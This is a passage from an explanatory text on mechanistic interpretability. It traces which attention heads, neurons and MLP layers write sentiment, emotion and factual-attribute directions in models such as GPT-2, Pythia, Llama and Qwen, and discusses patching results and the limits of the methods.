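joint effect − sum of separate effects = 2.7 − (1.8 + 0.2) = 0.7

Testing every pair would take too many runs, but we can look for likely partners. We remove head A, compare every later component's contribution with its normal value, and pick the components whose contributions shifted to offset the removal. We then replace these together with head A and repeat the comparison, since other components may respond. Once we have fixed every component that responds, the fall in the score is again just the sum of the contributions, but the effect on the answer is still informative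 if we compare it with the effect of replacing random sets as large as the expanded one.

Ahmad and colleagues found joint tests useful in the models with two main neurons. Changing the signal in both neurons moved some of the later directions more than changing it in either one alone. For small changes, the joint response was larger than the sum of the separate responses. When they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

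Restoring heads one at a time can be just as misleading. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines 54 sets of heads whose removal impairs a model's language. With a set removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly, compared with 8.5 when intact. Restoring the whole set raised the median to 8, while restoring only the most helpful single head tested raised it to 5.5. Most of these heads would have seemed unimportant if judged by single restorations, although together they accounted for nearly all of the damage.

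## Which components write the sentiment direction?

Tigges and colleagues carried out the fullest early trace of a real sentiment direction. They looked for the direction, the attention heads that carry the signal and some of the neurons that change it. Their models are old and small by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest Pythia model in the study has 2.8 billion parameters. Later studies have followed emotion directions in newer models, though many of them identify only the layers involved, not the heads or neurons.

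### Five ways to find the direction

The main prompts were film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative, and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible".

Tigges and colleagues derived a direction from the activations at the adjective in five ways. They used a difference of means and a logistic-regression probe, as described earlier. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the line between their centres. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the line along which the activations vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

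The similarities below come from the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The flip rates come from the best layer of Pythia-1.4B and show how often patching along the direction reversed the model's preference between positive and negative words.

| Method | Cosine similarity to the difference of means | Flips on template reviews | Flips on real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 82% | 17% |
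| Logistic-regression probe | 0.99 | 86% | 17% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 73% | 12% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 73% | 15% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 100% | 54% |
| Random direction | 0.005 | 0% | 1% |

The probe and the difference of means are almost the same vector, so a trace would hardly depend on which we chose. The two aren't always this close; Mehrafarin and Konstas found them far apart for their reasoning probes.

About a quarter of the DAS direction's squared length lies outside the difference of means, so the two agree less well than their cosine similarity of 0.87 may suggest. DAS also flipped three times as many answers on real reviews. That advantage may be partly genuine and partly the result of activating pathways that are normally dormant. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged this risk and kept the simpler methods as a check.

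### Nine heads in GPT-2 Small

The circuit was found by path patching backward from the answer. Four attention heads had a direct effect of at least 5% on the answer: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. Head 8.5 is head 5 in layer 8, with both counted from zero.

Three of these heads attend mainly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attends mostly to the second "movie", and head 9.2 attends to both that word and the adjective. The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so some earlier component must have put sentiment there. Patching the routes into 8.5 and 9.2 revealed heads 7.1 and 7.5, which read the adjective and verb and write at the second "movie". Their effects on the answer by this route were 7% and 4%. Lower cut-offs added three weaker heads with the same roles.

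| Heads | Read mainly from | Write at |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Adjective and verb | Second "movie" |
| 8.5, 9.10 | Second "movie" | Final "is" |
| 9.2 | Adjective, verb and second "movie" | Final "is" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Adjective and verb | Final "is" |

Tigges and colleagues call the second "movie" a summary position, a token where the model collects information from earlier words and where later heads read it.

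The sentiment at the adjective and verb comes from their embeddings, so no head is needed to write it there. In patching experiments, the answer didn't depend on what other components added at those words. K-means clusters fitted to the embeddings of some adjectives also correctly sorted all the held-out adjectives and 83% of the verbs by sentiment.

The rest of the trace is less direct evidence about the sentiment direction, because Tigges and colleagues scored every patch by the logit difference. The six heads that write at the final "is" might read sentiment but write something else, such as a vector that raises the logit of "great" without lying along d. The circuit may also omit heads that write along d but don't affect this answer.

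Heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 are the best candidates for writers, since they bring sentiment to a token that had none. Direct feature attribution at "movie" would show how much each adds along d.

### How much of the effect runs along the direction

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the circuit depends on the sentiment direction. They patched the circuit at the adjective and verb with values from the opposite review, first along the direction alone and then along all directions.

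Patching along the direction alone flipped 58.3% of the predictions and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching along all directions flipped 97% and lowered it by 75%. The single direction produced 60% as many flips as patching all directions, but 73% as large a drop in the logit difference. The flip rate makes the direction look less important because it counts only changes that push the logit difference past zero.

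By either measure, one direction out of 768 accounts for most of the effect, but a substantial part lies outside it. "Incredible" and "horrible" differ in more than tone, and some of those other differences may also affect the answer. This test concerns what the heads read at the adjective and verb, so it can't confirm that heads 7.1 and 7.5 write along d at "movie".

### Sentiment stored at commas

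Pythia-2.8B relied on summary positions more heavily in a harder task. In each prompt, one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with, for example, "John feels very". The model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous".

The heads with the largest direct effects attend from the last token to "feels" and to the repeated name. At those two tokens, other heads (and some of the same ones) attend mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". Head 12.17 was by far the most important of the heads that write only at the name and "feels". The signal therefore moves at least twice before reaching the last token, first from the phrase to the comma and then from the comma to the name or "feels". Tigges and colleagues didn't fully work out which components write at the comma.

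To measure how much the commas matter, they froze attention and swapped the value vectors that heads read from the commas, from the phrases before them, or from both. Swapping only the commas lowered the logit difference by 37%, swapping only the phrases lowered it by 38%, and swapping both lowered it by 75%.

The summaries mattered more when irrelevant text followed each preference. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases when the text continued straight after each preference, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

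A test on natural text used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classifies correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. One intervention removed the DAS direction at every layer, either from all tokens or only from commas. A separate intervention replaced each comma's whole activation with an average one.

| Intervention | Fall in accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in logit difference |
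|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed from all tokens | 38 points | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction removed from commas only | 18 points | 36% | 18% |
| Whole comma activation replaced by the mean | 19 points | 38% | 17% |
| Random directions removed from all tokens | under 1 point | under 2% | under 1% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures 76% and 36%, while its main text gives 38% and 18% for the same results. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so accuracy could fall by at most 50 points. A drop of 38 points is 76% of that, and a drop of 18 points is 36%.

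The abstract also describes the loss at commas as nearly half of the total. This is correct for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but by logit difference the commas account for only a quarter (18 of 71). Small changes at the commas may have flipped reviews that the model had only narrowly classified correctly.

Removing one direction from the activations at the commas did about as much damage as replacing those activations entirely, so the commas seem to carry little besides sentiment that matters for this task. The similar results also make a dormant pathway at the commas less likely.

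### Do newer models use summary positions?

Later evidence on punctuation is mixed, and much of it comes from other tasks. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about simple facts and rules. They then set either the activations of full stops and question marks or all other activations to zero. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

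Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for summaries than it looks. The question mark comes at the end of the prompt, where the model probably forms its answer, so it's not surprising that this token alone is enough in the last few layers. Swapping the first full stop's activation is more informative, because it should change the answer only if the full stop holds information about the sentence before it. The swap worked best at layer 4 in both GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model, reaching about 60% in the latter, and had almost no effect in Gemma. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowered performance, but deletion also changes the text the model has to process.

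Sofroniew and colleagues found something like a summary position in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. They measured their emotion vectors' scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model's reply. These scores correlated at 0.87 with the scores averaged over the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The test used only eight prompts.

When a text mentioned a person again, the emotion linked to that person also reappeared in later layers, much as sentiment reaches the repeated name in Pythia. Sofroniew and colleagues did not trace these correlations to particular heads. The correlations show that emotional information reaches tokens with no emotional content, but not that the model's reply depends on the information at those tokens.

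### Neurons that handle negation

"Fail" is negative by itself but positive in "You never fail", and the word's embedding can't account for that change. On 27 such examples in GPT-2 Small, Tigges and colleagues compared the sentiment score at the negated word after the first layer and after the tenth. The score flipped between positive and negative in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on which sentiment direction they used, so some component between those layers must write the opposite sentiment.

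Tigges and colleagues suspected the MLP layers and compared the output vector of each neuron with the sentiment direction. Most were nearly perpendicular to it, but a few were strongly aligned, and several of those responded to recognisable patterns:

- Neuron 1605 in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation.
- Neuron 671 in layer 5 activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't".
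- Neuron 828 in layer 6 seems to activate on "however" and similar phrases after something negative.
- Neuron 1237 in layer 6 activates strongly on "but" after "not bad".

They traced the inputs of the "not hesitate" neuron by direct attribution, comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Three heads (1.0, 3.10 and 3.11) and the MLP in layer 2 contributed most to the difference. Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always".

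A few neurons supplied most of the layer 2 MLP's contribution. One of them usually activates on words such as "not" and "don't". In "I would not hesitate", it is active at "not" but inactive at "hesitate", whereas in "I would always hesitate" it is active at "hesitate". Its activation at "hesitate" therefore helps to distinguish the two phrases, which is unexpected given the words it usually activates on.

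This part of the study comes closest to tracing the direction itself, because it starts with neurons that write along d and works back. It is also the least tested part. Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and the alignment of a neuron's output vector with d doesn't show how much the neuron writes on a given prompt. A simple next step would be to remove the "not hesitate" neuron and measure the sentiment score at "hesitate".

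Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resolves negation partway through the network. Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers give an emotion word similar scores whether or not the text negates it. In late layers, the score stays high for the plain statement but falls almost to zero for the negated one. In GPT-2, negation moved the sentiment score to the opposite side. This difference makes sense if "not angry" removes anger without implying any particular other emotion, whereas sentiment runs between positive and negative, so negating one can imply the other.

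### Tracing emotion directions with the projection as the score

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the closest later study, *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and repeated it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to reply with one of six emotions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For each emotion and layer, they averaged the activations and subtracted the mean over all six emotions. They therefore traced the tone the model was about to adopt, whereas Tigges and colleagues traced the tone of a text the model had read.

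They used the projection onto these directions as the score. For neurons, they used direct feature attribution. For attention, they zeroed one head at a time and measured how much the projection fell immediately after the same layer. No other component runs between the head and the point where they read the score, so the fall equals the dot product of the head's output with the direction. This step therefore also finds only direct effects, although they present it as a causal analysis.

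The tests on new prompts could have failed because later layers recomputed after each intervention. Zeroing two to four of the top neurons in every layer sharply lowered the projection summed over all layers, and zeroing up to 128 per layer lowered it only a little more. Zeroing a handful of heads per layer gave a similar curve, while random neurons and heads had almost no effect. Two neurons in each of 28 layers is still 56 neurons, so the signal is concentrated within layers but spread across the network.

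For each emotion, Wang and colleagues then assembled a circuit of about 560 neurons and heads. When they added these components' average activity from emotional replies, without any instruction about emotion, 99.65% of replies had the intended tone. Adding the emotion direction to Llama's residual stream had worked in 91% of cases. In Qwen, the same kind of steering worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training caused the low rates. Emotion directions found by the same method don't necessarily affect every model in the same way.

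The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.06) but many more attention heads (0.45). The same general-purpose heads may therefore carry different emotions depending on the context, while MLP neurons add what is specific to each emotion.

*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It located heads that affect emotion directions at a middle layer and at the final layer of a vision-language model. The later heads affected the directions for the whole range of emotions. Neurons in the middle of the network represented causes such as killing, and later ones represented the resulting emotion, such as anger.

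### One direction or several?

Tigges and colleagues say they may have found the difference between a "positive" and a "negative" direction instead of a single direction with two ends. They argue that the question has no definite answer. If v is a direction for emotionally charged words in general and d is the sentiment direction, then v + d represents positive sentiment and v − d represents negative sentiment. The vectors v and d can be calculated from v + d and v − d, and vice versa.

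The two descriptions are geometrically equivalent, but different components could still write the positive and negative signals. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports evidence for this in three Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt gave good or bad news, such as acceptance or rejection by a PhD programme, and the good and bad versions shared a neutral counterpart about receiving an email. Patching the residual stream had its largest effect at 53% to 66% of the model's depth for good news and at 14% to 27% for bad news.

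The measure behind this result is unbalanced. It compares words such as "congratulations" with six words meant to be negative, but five of those are flat or neutral, such as "okay" and "noted", and only "sorry" clearly responds to bad news. The early peak also fits poorly with *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that patching Llama 3.2 1B changed the inferred emotion mainly at attention layers 9 to 11 of 16, and that patching early layers had no effect. The studies used different tasks, so both could be right, but confirming the early peak would require a more balanced measure.

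Results from larger sets of emotions also suggest that one direction captures only part of how a model represents sentiment. Among the 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation runs from negative to positive and accounts for 26% of the variance. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative versions of the same event, and separates a shared sentiment direction from additional structure that varies with context.

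Removing emotion directions has had smaller effects in newer models than in Pythia. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, derived eight emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models. Using only the scores along these directions, a probe could tell positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Yet removing the directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than an equally large random change did. On film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and could have been due to chance.

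This is compatible with the 38-point fall in Pythia because the interventions differed. Khan and colleagues intervened at one layer and scaled the removal to match the random change, while Tigges and colleagues completely removed a trained direction at every layer. Later layers in Qwen could rebuild the signal or use what remained. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a large effect from removing a positive–negative axis in three models, including Qwen3-8B, but measures it with a separate classifier that reads the altered activations. This shows that the classifier depends on the axis, but doesn't establish whether the model does.

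We can test whether the same components write both ends of the direction by adding a neutral prompt to the trace. For each component, we subtract its output along d on the neutral prompt from its output on the positive prompt, and its output on the negative prompt from its output on the neutral one. The two differences add up to the component's total contribution, which is its output on the positive prompt minus its output on the negative twin. If head A writes 3.0 after "loved", 1.0 after "bought" and 0.5 after "hated", its total of 2.5 consists of 2.0 for the positive half and 0.5 for the negative half. If other heads had most of their total in the negative half across many prompts, that would be good evidence that the model writes positive and negative sentiment through partly separate components.

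## Which components write directions for factual attributes?

Sentiment can enter the residual stream with the embedding of a single adjective, but a fact about a person usually can't come from one token's embedding, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player. The model has to combine the two names and retrieve the sport from its weights.

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", we can look for the attribute at two tokens. At "Jordan", a probe can read the sport before the model has processed the rest of the prompt. At the final "of", the direction is the unembedding vector for "basketball", and the score is the logit for "basketball". MLP layers write most of the signal at "Jordan", while both attention heads and MLP layers write the answer at "of".

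### Enrichment at the name, extraction at the end

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account. It studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token of a subject's name to see what the models represent there. They measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose with depth to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it was only 4% for the average of the name's token embeddings. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last token of the name cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They call the process that raises this share subject enrichment.

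They then blocked attention from the final token to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. In 68% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the final token ranked the right answer first, compared with 31% for MLP layers. At the subject's last token, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads don't simply copy the most prominent word there.

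Geva and colleagues concluded that early MLPs add many attributes to the subject's representation, information about the relation reaches the final token, and attention heads then extract the requested attribute. Their measure of enrichment counts any word associated with the subject, such as "quarterback" or "retired" for the American football player Joe Montana. It therefore shows that MLPs add a lot of information about the subject, but doesn't identify which layer writes along the direction for a particular attribute.

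### Four partial contributions to the answer

Chughtai and colleagues examined the final token in more detail, using 106 prompts about ten relations in Pythia-2.8B. They split each head's direct contribution to the right answer between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens, and found four groups of writers:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks, so some still raise "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
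- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They raise many answers of the right kind, such as sports, without favouring the correct one.
- Mixed heads draw on both sources.
- MLP layers at the final token also raise many answers of the right kind. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output favoured "Niger" and "Burk", the start of "Burkina Faso".

Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit. When asked for the country of the Colosseum, the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Albania" is a country and "Rome" is associated with the Colosseum, but only "Italy" gets strong contributions for both reasons.

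This account differs from the earlier one, in which the final token uses the relation to select an attribute from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention clearly depended on the requested attribute, all for attributes related to countries. Most of the selection seems to come from adding contributions.

To test whether each group matters, they removed its direct contribution to the logits and measured the increase in loss:

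| Relation | Original loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

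Every group contributes, but its importance depends heavily on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary. They found the same types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows theoretically that this kind of addition can be enough for recall. It constructs a one-layer model without MLPs in which a relation head and a subject head together predict the right attribute. The construction doesn't prove that large models learn the same solution.

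### One head and one fact

Head 22.15 is a mixed head. Chughtai and colleagues give its contributions for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", split by source token in the same way as the sentiment contributions earlier:

| Word | From the name | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

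The relation tokens alone would rank "games" first, but the name tokens favour "basketball" enough to put it ahead when the two contributions are added. Tokens outside these two groups contribute the remaining 0.004 of the total for "basketball".

Most of the name's contribution is not specific to basketball. The name also contributes 0.354 to "football", so it adds only 0.043 along the direction for "basketball" minus "football". This head mainly helps establish that the answer is related to sport.

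The 1.026 from the relation tokens may also include information about Jordan that earlier heads copied to those tokens. To test for this, Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the earlier relation tokens to the name. On the same prompt about the American football player Tom Brady, "football" fell from first to tenth among the words that head 22.15 extracted from the relation. But for Jordan, "basketball" rose from second to first, so this copying doesn't explain its high rank there.

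Relays may matter more in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head favoured the correct sport for different athletes while attending only to the relation. Blocking attention from the relation to the name stopped the head from favouring the correct sport.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, studied how Pythia-2.8B produces an athlete's sport at the athlete's name. The series used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

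They first patched each component's direct route to the answer, using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, and these usually attended to the last token of the name. The most important, head 16.20, affected the answer directly and also wrote to the name's position, where several other important heads read its output.

The team then turned this head into a probe. For each sport, they combined the head's matrix W with the sport's unembedding vector u:

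d_sport = Wᵀu_sport

We used the same step in the sentiment example to trace a head's output back to its source token. At layer 16, choosing the sport with the highest score gave the right answer for 98% of the athletes. Because the directions come from the model's weights, the probe needs no training data. At least one head reads these directions.

When applied to earlier layers, the probe identified the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8. Accuracy fell only a little when the prompt was just the name, so the model looks up the sport even without a question about it.

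Replacing attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages also did little harm. The team concluded that layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name and that MLP layers 2 to 6 convert them into a representation of the athlete. With both simplifications, the probe was right for 85% of athletes at layer 6 and for up to 94% when more MLP layers were included.

These results come close to tracing a concept score back to the layers that write it, but they measure the probe's accuracy rather than how much each layer adds to the score. Direct feature attribution along d_sport would measure those contributions.

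Chughtai and colleagues also list head 16.20 as a subject head for sports, yet removing the subject heads' direct contributions raised the loss on sport prompts by only 17%. The two studies use different measures. Comparing athletes in different sports isolates which sport the model predicts, while next-token loss also depends on whether it predicts a sport at all. Relation heads and MLPs at the final token do much to make the model predict a sport.

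### Why the lookup didn't divide into neurons

The next step was to explain MLP layers 2 to 6 neuron by neuron. For athletes with two-token names, the input to these layers is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. No linear function of that sum can look up the sport. It would have to satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

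so it couldn't recognise the two basketball players without also responding to at least one of the mixed-up names. The layers need something like a logical AND between first name and surname.

The simplest explanation would be that single neurons each detect certain full names and write everything the model knows about those people. Google DeepMind tested this in three ways:

- The MLP layers should then work independently. But replacing the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average noticeably reduced performance, especially for signals from layer 2.
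- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team removed neurons one at a time for nine facts about Michael Jordan and found almost no correlation between their effects on different facts. The exception was a moderate correlation between two years, 1984 for his draft into the NBA and 1992 for the Olympics.
- Each neuron that writes the sport should compute the AND itself. In the median case, only about 23% of its extra response to the full name arose in its own activation function. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have done part of the work.

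The measure in the third test compares four names. For a neuron with activation a, it is

a(Michael Jordan) − a(Keith Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) + a(Keith Smith)

The result is zero if the neuron only adds its responses to the two names, and positive if it responds specially to the combination.

The team also considered whether early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code that later layers look up. Pure scrambling would leave the sport unreadable until the lookup began, but the accuracy of newly trained probes rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLP outputs broke up the additive structure of the names by about 60% to 70% on the team's measure. A mixture of scrambling and lookup therefore remains possible, but that hypothesis makes few falsifiable predictions.

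One neuron, 6045 in layer 5, did have a recognisable role. It distinguished baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89 and wrote a baseball signal that head 16.20 reads. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while setting it to zero raised the loss more than three times as much, to 0.559. The neuron also partly amplified a baseball signal that was already present, and on Wikipedia it responded to unrelated text such as "External Links".

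The researchers considered their attempt to explain the lookup mostly a failure. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball barely helps predict which sport George Brett plays, so training may not have favored neat intermediate steps. The experiment also used only 1,500 facts, which is little data for studying five layers of about 10,000 neurons each.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store chosen facts instead of dissecting trained ones. This can show how an MLP could store facts, but a trained model may do it differently.

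### Newer models and alternative paths

Early MLPs matter more in some models than in others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models by adding noise to the subject's embeddings and restoring individual layers. At the subject's last token, early MLPs had large effects in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects.

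However, disrupting those attention layers in Qwen after restoring the signal hardly changed the result. Choe and colleagues think this test suppressed attention too weakly, and setting the layers' outputs to zero did support a role for attention. The original pattern would also fit if any one of several layers could supply the signal.

Early attention can have a large effect without storing the fact, since it may only bring together the parts of a name that MLPs need for the lookup. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar division in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Among single layers, only the attention in layer 0 had a large effect, at about 0.23, and no MLP layer exceeded roughly 0.03. But restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together gave 0.78, so testing one layer at a time would have missed most of the MLPs' role.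 Adding the attention in layer 0 raised the effect to 0.94.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that still works in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is":

1. They copied the representation of the name from one layer into all later layers, and found the earliest layer from which the model still answered "German". This was layer 9.
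2. They fed the name's original embedding directly into a later layer. The skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates.
3. Jumping straight to layer 5 produced "English", the answer for Gates. Jumping to layer 4 still produced "German", so they kept layer 4.
4. They took layer 4's output and again jumped as far ahead as possible, this time to layer 8. They repeated this until the name needed no more processing.

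For most facts, the search found a path through several layers, often skipping the layers in between. When the search continued past the original endpoint, it usually found at least one alternative path, which was longer and used deeper layers.

The search tests only whether the model still answers correctly, so a skipped layer could strengthen the attribute in an ordinary run. The alternative paths likewise show only what the layers can do when researchers reroute the signal.

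### How many heads carry a relation?

Directions can also represent a relation, such as "plays a sport", instead of its value, such as "basketball". Popovič and Färber measured how widely the signal for such probes is spread across heads. For each relation, they ranked the heads by absolute HeadScore and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the total. The earlier finding that probes were more precise when fewer heads carried the signal is based on this count.

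They also compared the probes' results with Wikidata, a public database of facts. These are some of the relations for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Relation | Possible values in Wikidata | Average number of relations linking a pair | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Crosses (as a bridge does a river) | 15,572 | 1.09 | 90% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 41% |
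| Part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 40% |

Probes generally did better when a relation had fewer possible values and the two things it connected had fewer other links between them. The number of values can't be the whole explanation, since "crosses" has seven times as many values as "sport" but a higher F1 score. Popovič and Färber note that they can't separate the possible causes with their data.

The mix of heads that write the attribute values also varies by attribute. Among the ten heads with the largest contributions in Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues counted two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads for sports, and four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads for countries. Some heads contributed to both, such as head 13.31, which seems to specialise in places and positions. A head found by tracing one attribute may therefore write many others.

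### Why facts and sentiment need different methods

In the film reviews, the embeddings of the adjective and verb already carried sentiment, and attention heads moved it to later tokens. Splitting each head's output by source token, and tracing back through any intermediate tokens, therefore explains much of how sentiment got there. When a sport is read at "Jordan", the same method leads back to "Michael" and "Jordan" but doesn't show the main step, which is how the MLPs combine the two names.

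Direct feature attribution can still divide the sport score exactly among the MLP layers. We can apply the four-name comparison to each layer's contribution to find the part that depends on the full name. Suppose a layer writes 3.0 along the basketball direction for "Michael Jordan", 0.6 for "Keith Jordan", 0.5 for "Michael Smith" and 0.2 for "Keith Smith". The combination of first name and surname accounts for 3.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.1. The embedding at the last token always gives zero in this test because it depends only on the surname. Since the score is a sum, the layers' results add up to the result for the whole score.

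Gradients are riskier for this kind of lookup because a component's effect can depend strongly on whether the other name is present. In the earlier comparison, attribution patching had larger errors on factual recall than on choosing a name, although the prompts also differed in other ways. Patching several MLP layers together is safer than using a gradient or patching one layer at a time.

Direct attribution to heads at the final token also works well for facts, but we need two counterfactual prompts to find all the main components that write the answer. Suppose the original prompt asks for Michael Jordan's sport. If we replace Jordan with Tom Brady, relation heads and MLPs write nearly the same amount for "basketball" on both prompts, so their contributions mostly cancel. If we keep Jordan and ask for his country instead, the contributions of many subject heads cancel, because those heads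 extract "basketball" either way.
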